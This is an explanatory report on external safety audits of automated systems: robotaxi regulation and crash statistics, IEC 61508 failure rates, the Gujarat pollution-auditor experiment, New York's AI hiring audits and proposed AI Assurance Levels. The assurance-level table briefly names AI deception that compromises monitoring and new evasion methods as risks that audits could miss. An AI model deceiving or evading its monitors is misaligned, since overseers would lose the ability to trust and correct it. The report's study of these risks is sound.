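The UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules for automated driving in June 2026. They consist of Regulation No. 185, which binds the countries that apply it, and a technical regulation that other countries can adopt. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system covering the software's full life cycle. Such a system includes procedures for finding hazards, approving releases and responding to incidents.

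Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a government approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the manufacturer's safety case. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. Regulators also audit whether its test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The January draft of the technical regulation called for periodic independent audits, both internal and external, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

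According to meeting records in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits a technology whose dangers nobody can list in full, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so one lenient authority could let a vehicle with a poorly argued safety case into many markets.

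Work on the rules continues. GlobalAutoRegs, a tracker of vehicle regulation, lists an October 2026 British paper that raises the possibility of new requirements for when a car does not receive expected remote support. The European Commission proposed harmonising the audit provisions and adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

Britain expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the UN rules do not apply automatically. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

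### What road miles can prove

Letting the cars drive and counting the deaths seems to be a simpler test. If they drive *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on their death rate is about 3/*n* deaths per mile, because the chance of seeing no deaths when three are expected is about 5%.

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse, it would have to drive this far without a death:

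*n* = 3 / (1.10 / 100,000,000) ≈ 273 million miles

NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports a separate estimate of 1.12 for that period, which gives 268 million miles.

A fleet twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail this test. It would still average 1.5 deaths in 273 million miles, and the chance of no deaths would be only 22%.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about the required distance. But its cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit several vehicles, including an empty Waymo stopped in traffic, and one person died. If the test counts deaths regardless of fault, one death raises the required distance to about 431 million miles, and two raise it to about 572 million. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant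 result on deaths.

The national rate is also only a rough standard for a city robotaxi, because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same miles say more about them. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. With this many crashes, chance alone would move the reduction only between about 79% and 85%. The comparison group matters more, and Waymo's researchers build it in four steps:

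1. They take police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles, so counting it once would make people look safer than a fleet that records every crash one of its cars is in.
3. They raise the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.
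4. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes.

The third step helps Waymo, but without that correction the reduction would still be about 74%, based on a human rate of about 2.56. Location makes a bigger difference. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco, where the human rate is 6.71, and 65% in Los Angeles, where it is 2.49.

The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and Waymo's cities get little snow. Its human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating that average is a safety benefit, but it does not show that the cars match a competent and careful driver, the standard in the UN regulation. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) makes the same distinction and cautions that results from one company may not apply to others. It proposes judging cars by their behaviour, such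 as how they anticipate hazards and interact with other road users.

The comparison covers only surface streets, so it contains no evidence about the freeway construction zones that worried California.

Outsiders can check much of this work. Waymo publishes its mileage by location, the crash data for human drivers, and a list that links each crash to its federal report. A researcher could look for missing injury crashes, remove the correction for unreported ones, or choose different location weights. But the mileage comes from Waymo, and some fields in the federal reports may be confidential.

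Peer review and insurance claims offer some further support. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is a peer-reviewed application of the method to 56.7 million miles. A study conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Claims are a useful cross-check because they do not depend on police reports, but Waymo supplied data for that study too.

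### New software and old miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. The combined record shows how many injury crashes these cars have had, but passengers and regulators also want to know whether the version now on the road is safe.

A crash rate pooled across software versions can hide a bad update. Suppose older versions drove 250 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and a new version then drove 20 million miles with 1.5 per million. The new version's rate is two and a half times as high, but the pooled rate rises only from 0.6 to 0.67.

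Restarting the count with every update would discard most of the evidence. At about four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have to run one unchanged version for 68 weeks to cover 273 million miles. Even for crashes with serious injuries, which human drivers have at a rate of 0.21 per million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without one, which would take three and a half weeks. Companies cannot reasonably postpone safety fixes that long to collect data on a single version.

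Waymo defends pooling data from different software releases by noting that researchers also combine data from different manufacturers when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooled data is reasonable for judging a technology's overall benefit, but it is weaker evidence for approving a particular release. Waymo uses internal tests and its safety case for those approvals. An auditor should ask what changed, which earlier evidence still applies, and how the new version performed in situations that the old one handled well.

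### Safety functions that fail silently

After a crash, a company knows that something went wrong, but in a plant, the part that should stop a dangerous process can break without any visible sign. A stuck relay or seized shut-off valve may go unnoticed until someone or something tries to use it.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels. A safety function might be shutting off a chlorine pump when the dose becomes dangerous. For functions that have to act no more than once a year, the levels correspond to these average probabilities of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the function does not work when the plant needs it:

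| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

For a simple function with one channel, engineers can estimate the probability like this:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ *λ* × *T* / 2

Here *λ* is the hourly rate of dangerous failures that automatic checks do not detect, and *T* is the number of hours between tests. The formula divides by two because a fault can start at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

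Suppose the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure every 57 years:

| Test interval | Calculation | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 | 0.0088 | 2 |
| Two years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 17,520 / 2 | 0.0175 | 1 |

Skipping every other test therefore lowers the function by one level, even though the equipment is the same. If the chlorine reached a dangerous level once every ten years, the function would fail to stop it about once every 1,140 years with yearly tests, and about once every 570 years with tests every two years.

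The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden fault, but a technician might send a test signal to a valve without checking that it closes. If yearly tests miss a tenth of the faults, and those faults stay hidden until the plant replaces the equipment after ten years, the average rises to about 0.017. That is also level 1, even though the maintenance records show a test every year. An auditor should therefore watch a test or read a record of exactly what the technician did. A good result would not establish the level by itself, because IEC 61508 also sets requirements for the hardware's design and how engineers develop the system.

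### Why a learned model has no simple failure rate

This calculation suits a relay, which breaks at random as it ages. A trained model fails because it receives an input it handles badly, not because it wears out, and every copy of the same model will usually fail on that input too. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often the plant produces such inputs, which may change with the season, the water source or a new pump. Repeating last year's test will probably give the same result, and retraining the model makes its earlier record less relevant.

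IEC 61508 faces a similar difficulty with ordinary software. The standard prescribes development and checking methods that become stricter at higher safety integrity levels, instead of assigning software a random failure rate. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

An auditor could try to measure a model's failure probability directly. As with the connection tests, showing that the probability is below 1 in 100 would take about 300 successes without a failure. The tests can run on a simulator, but they support the claim only if they resemble the emergencies the plant will face. If the plant has such an emergency once a decade, the auditor will have few examples to base the tests on.

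If the conventional shutdown system is independent of the AI, the auditor can rate it without rating the model. But the AI can still change how often the plant needs the shutdown. If dangerous chlorine levels became ten times as frequent, an unstopped overdose would be expected once every 114 years instead of once every 1,140, even with the same well-tested valve. The auditor should therefore compare how often the shutdown acted before and after the plant installed the AI.

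### Scenarios, simulation, field data and drills

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario test | Whether the system handles a known danger, such as a cut connection | How it handles dangers nobody listed |
| Simulation | How it handles thousands of variations, including ones too dangerous to stage | Problems that the simulator leaves out |
| Field data | What happened in real use, including surprises | Rates of very rare harms, or the safety of a version that has barely driven |
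| Surprise drill | Whether equipment, staff and procedures work together without warning | A precise failure rate, because drills are few |

Simulation makes it possible to test driving software on fatal crashes without waiting for new ones. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human crashes are a poor guide to mistakes that human drivers don't make, such as passing a school bus on the advice of someone in another state. The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. One way to check this is to run the same scenario on a track and in the simulator and compare the results.

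Field data becomes useful sooner if it includes near misses. A European Commission paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises tested warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. The records came from human drivers, so someone would have to repeat the test on robotaxis before relying on those measures.

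Even one surprise drill can reveal problems that the other methods usually miss, such as a recovery firm that does not answer its phone at 3 a.m. An auditor could cut the connection to a robotaxi carrying only a safety driver, or have a plant disconnect its AI during a night shift while a second operator stands by. However, a few drills cannot replace hundreds of cheaper tests.

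## Why external audits fail and what corrects them

An external auditor can use sound methods and still produce a worthless certificate. Many auditors depend on repeat business from the organisations they examine, whereas the inspectors who found OxRec's faults did not need the probation service to hire them again. Audits also fail when the scope leaves out the risky part, the criteria are vague, the auditor sees too little, the findings stay secret, or a bad result has no consequences.

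### When the client chooses and pays

The strongest evidence on how paying auditors affects their audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court set up a system that requires plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

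*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for a pollution audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. With fees that low, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported, even though the safeguards looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and new certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed an inaccurate report.

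The researchers had engineers from independent colleges make unannounced visits and repeat the measurements. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

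### The Gujarat experiment

In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator tested a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A common pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
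4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as compliant, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
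| Particle readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. This estimate is much less certain than the one for false reports. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

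Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour where a bad one was likely to lead to a serious penalty. Plants at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or a utility disconnection in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for plants just above it.

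The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise when they were introduced. The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

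### How far this carries over to AI

A pollution reading has a unit, a legal limit and a standard method, so a second engineer can repeat it. Some AI audits are just as easy to check. If a court keeps the inputs and the software version, a second auditor can recalculate 500 bail scores and should get the same results.

Tests of human overseers are harder to re-check because the results vary by chance. Suppose the night operators at a water plant notice 40% of planted faults, and two honest auditors each run 20 independent tests. The standard deviation of the difference between their results is:

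√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.15

The auditors could therefore differ by 30 percentage points without either doing anything wrong, and an accuracy bonus would partly reward luck. With 200 tests each, the plausible difference shrinks to about 10 points, but few plants could spare their operators for that many tests.

Re-checks help even less when auditors have to interpret a phrase such as "effectively overseen". Assigning and paying auditors independently should carry over better to AI audits, because auditors' motive to please a client does not depend on what they measure. This is an inference from the experiment, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. They also suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they would with a robotaxi company's software.

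### What New York's hiring audits produced

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a law requires AI audits but leaves most decisions to the organisations being audited. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them for race and sex bias every year, and must publish a summary. These tools do not jail or injure anyone, but the law was the first of its kind and researchers have studied its results closely.

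Auditors calculate an "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, most of which recruited from Cornell University (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

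That does not mean the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its tool meets that test. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

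Employers could also withhold bad results. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market score below that. Employers have a financial reason not to publish, since a published ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more than the fine for not publishing.

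The published audits also had problems. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 they could find up to November 2024. In this larger collection, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit can contain dozens of ratios.

The law lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or no information about its own hiring. Where real data are scarce, auditors may use "test data", and some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores give every group roughly the same selection rate, so they don't measure how the tool treats real applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

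Missing data could also change the results. In the example above, suppose the tool assessed another 20 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would fall to 40 / 120, or 33%, and the ratio to 0.67. If it instead advanced all 20 women, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8 under assumptions this extreme, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest. One auditor nonetheless declared that tools had "passed" in audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants.

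Enforcement was weak too. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached it. The department checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

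The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve. But nobody can yet say whether the law has reduced discrimination, because employers' discretion makes it unclear how many tools are in use and which results are missing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, had certified the aircraft but delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, who acted on the agency's behalf.

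A congressional committee reported in 2020 that some of these employees had failed to give the FAA important safety information. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed. The manuals for U.S. airlines did not mention MCAS.

The practical case for delegation is that a regulator would struggle to employ specialists in every aircraft system, and that flying became much safer over decades in which manufacturers' employees did some of the FAA's work. But those employees are in a worse position than Gujarat's auditors, who could at least look for another client. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for this role.

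Changing who paid the reviewers would not have solved the problem by itself. The FAA staff whom the pilots deceived did not work for Boeing, but they lacked the facts they needed. A company could mislead an independent auditor of its robotaxi or power grid in the same way if it chose which documents to hand over.

### Testing the remedies

Having a regulator assign auditors and pay them from a common fund has the best support, because both measures were part of the Gujarat package. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists other possible sources of payment, including insurers and an industry levy. Insurer funding could work for robotaxi crashes, because insurers want accurate information about risks they may have to pay for. But wrongful detentions rarely come to light, so an insurer would have little financial reason to look for them.

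Accreditation can exclude unqualified auditors, but Gujarat's auditors were certified and still filed false reports. Accreditation does more good if the accrediting body checks auditors' work and removes those who mislead the public.

The same is true of making auditors liable for false reports. If an auditor gains *g* from a false report and the chance of being penalized is *q*, the penalty must be larger than *g* / *q* to remove the incentive. For example, if a false report brings in $100,000 of repeat business and the auditor has a 1% chance of being penalized, the penalty has to exceed $10 million. If re-checks raise that chance to 20%, the threshold falls to $500,000. Heavy liability without re-checks might mainly discourage careful firms from offering audits.

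Outside researchers can find problems that paid auditors miss, as the studies of Local Law 144 show. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", legal protections for researchers and auditors who test systems in good faith and follow accepted practices. These would help someone whose testing breaks a company's terms of use, but a law would have to grant access to court records or a plant's logs separately.

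Audits need to be published somewhere the audited organisation does not control. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would post them all in one place. They also want earlier versions to stay available, because some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. For a power grid, the regulator could receive the full report while the public sees a version without details that would help an attacker.

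Publishing a fault does not correct it, so the regulator should also set a deadline for the correction, have the auditor repeat the failed test, and restrict the system if it fails again. None of the studies here tested such deadlines, but Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution when accurate reports exposed them to serious penalties.

Someone must also audit the auditors. The re-checks in Gujarat did this for individual measurements, and the Comptroller did it for the city department. Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent body with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors. It could re-check a random sample of audits without warning and rotate its reviewers to make collusion harder.

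### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose that every audit state how much confidence it justifies. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI, not to courts or water plants. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would benefit from more demand for audits.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
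|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly querying the system, with some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the system's internals, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
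| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine any area | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for these companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but could become so during 2027 with enough investment.

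The last column would be useful in any audit report. An auditor who had read only a water company's documents would have to state that the audit could not detect inattentive night operators. Labeling a weak audit does not improve it, though, and a company might still advertise "AAL-1" to customers who do not know it is the lowest level.

### Cost, expertise, leaks and false reassurance

Audits at these prices could keep small companies out of the market, but the estimates are for very large organisations. Recalculating a simple bail score would be much cheaper. Courts that use the same score could also share an audit of the formula, as long as each court tests its own judges and records. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reforms in Gujarat cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, although those figures depend on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

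The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most capable AI. Assigning auditors at random does little to keep them independent if only two firms are qualified and both hope to work for the audited company later. A lead auditor can hire specialists for narrow tasks, including people who recently left the company, if the report discloses their ties. Regulators could begin with the most dangerous systems while more auditors train, instead of requiring thousands of hurried audits at once.

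Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. A company can use secure rooms and contracts, and can divide sensitive material among separate audit teams so that nobody sees all of it. Secure computing can also hide the model from the auditor and the test questions from the company. The AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in public use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

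The most serious objection to external audits is that a bad one can be worse than none. A judge who hears that a risk score has "passed" may check it less carefully, and a city may stop looking for problems. This is a good argument against certificates based on random scores or documents alone, but a weaker one against auditing in general, since a provider that assesses its own bail score can give the public the same false comfort. Auditors can reduce the danger by reporting what they did not test and making the certificate expire when the software, the staff or the use changes substantially.

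### How to judge an audit report

A reader can check most of the weaknesses described here by looking for the answers to these questions:

- Who chose and paid the auditor, and does the auditor depend on this client for future work?
- Which software version, places and people did the audit cover, and who decided what to leave out?
- Do the data come from this organisation's real use of the system, and how much is missing?
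- Who set the pass mark, and did they set it before seeing the results?
- What did the auditor ask to see, and what did the organisation refuse?
- Did the auditor test whether the human overseers catch errors, or only confirm that they had training?
- Has anyone independent repeated some of the measurements?
- Could the auditor publish a bad result without the organisation's permission?
- What must the organisation correct, by what date, and who will test the correction?
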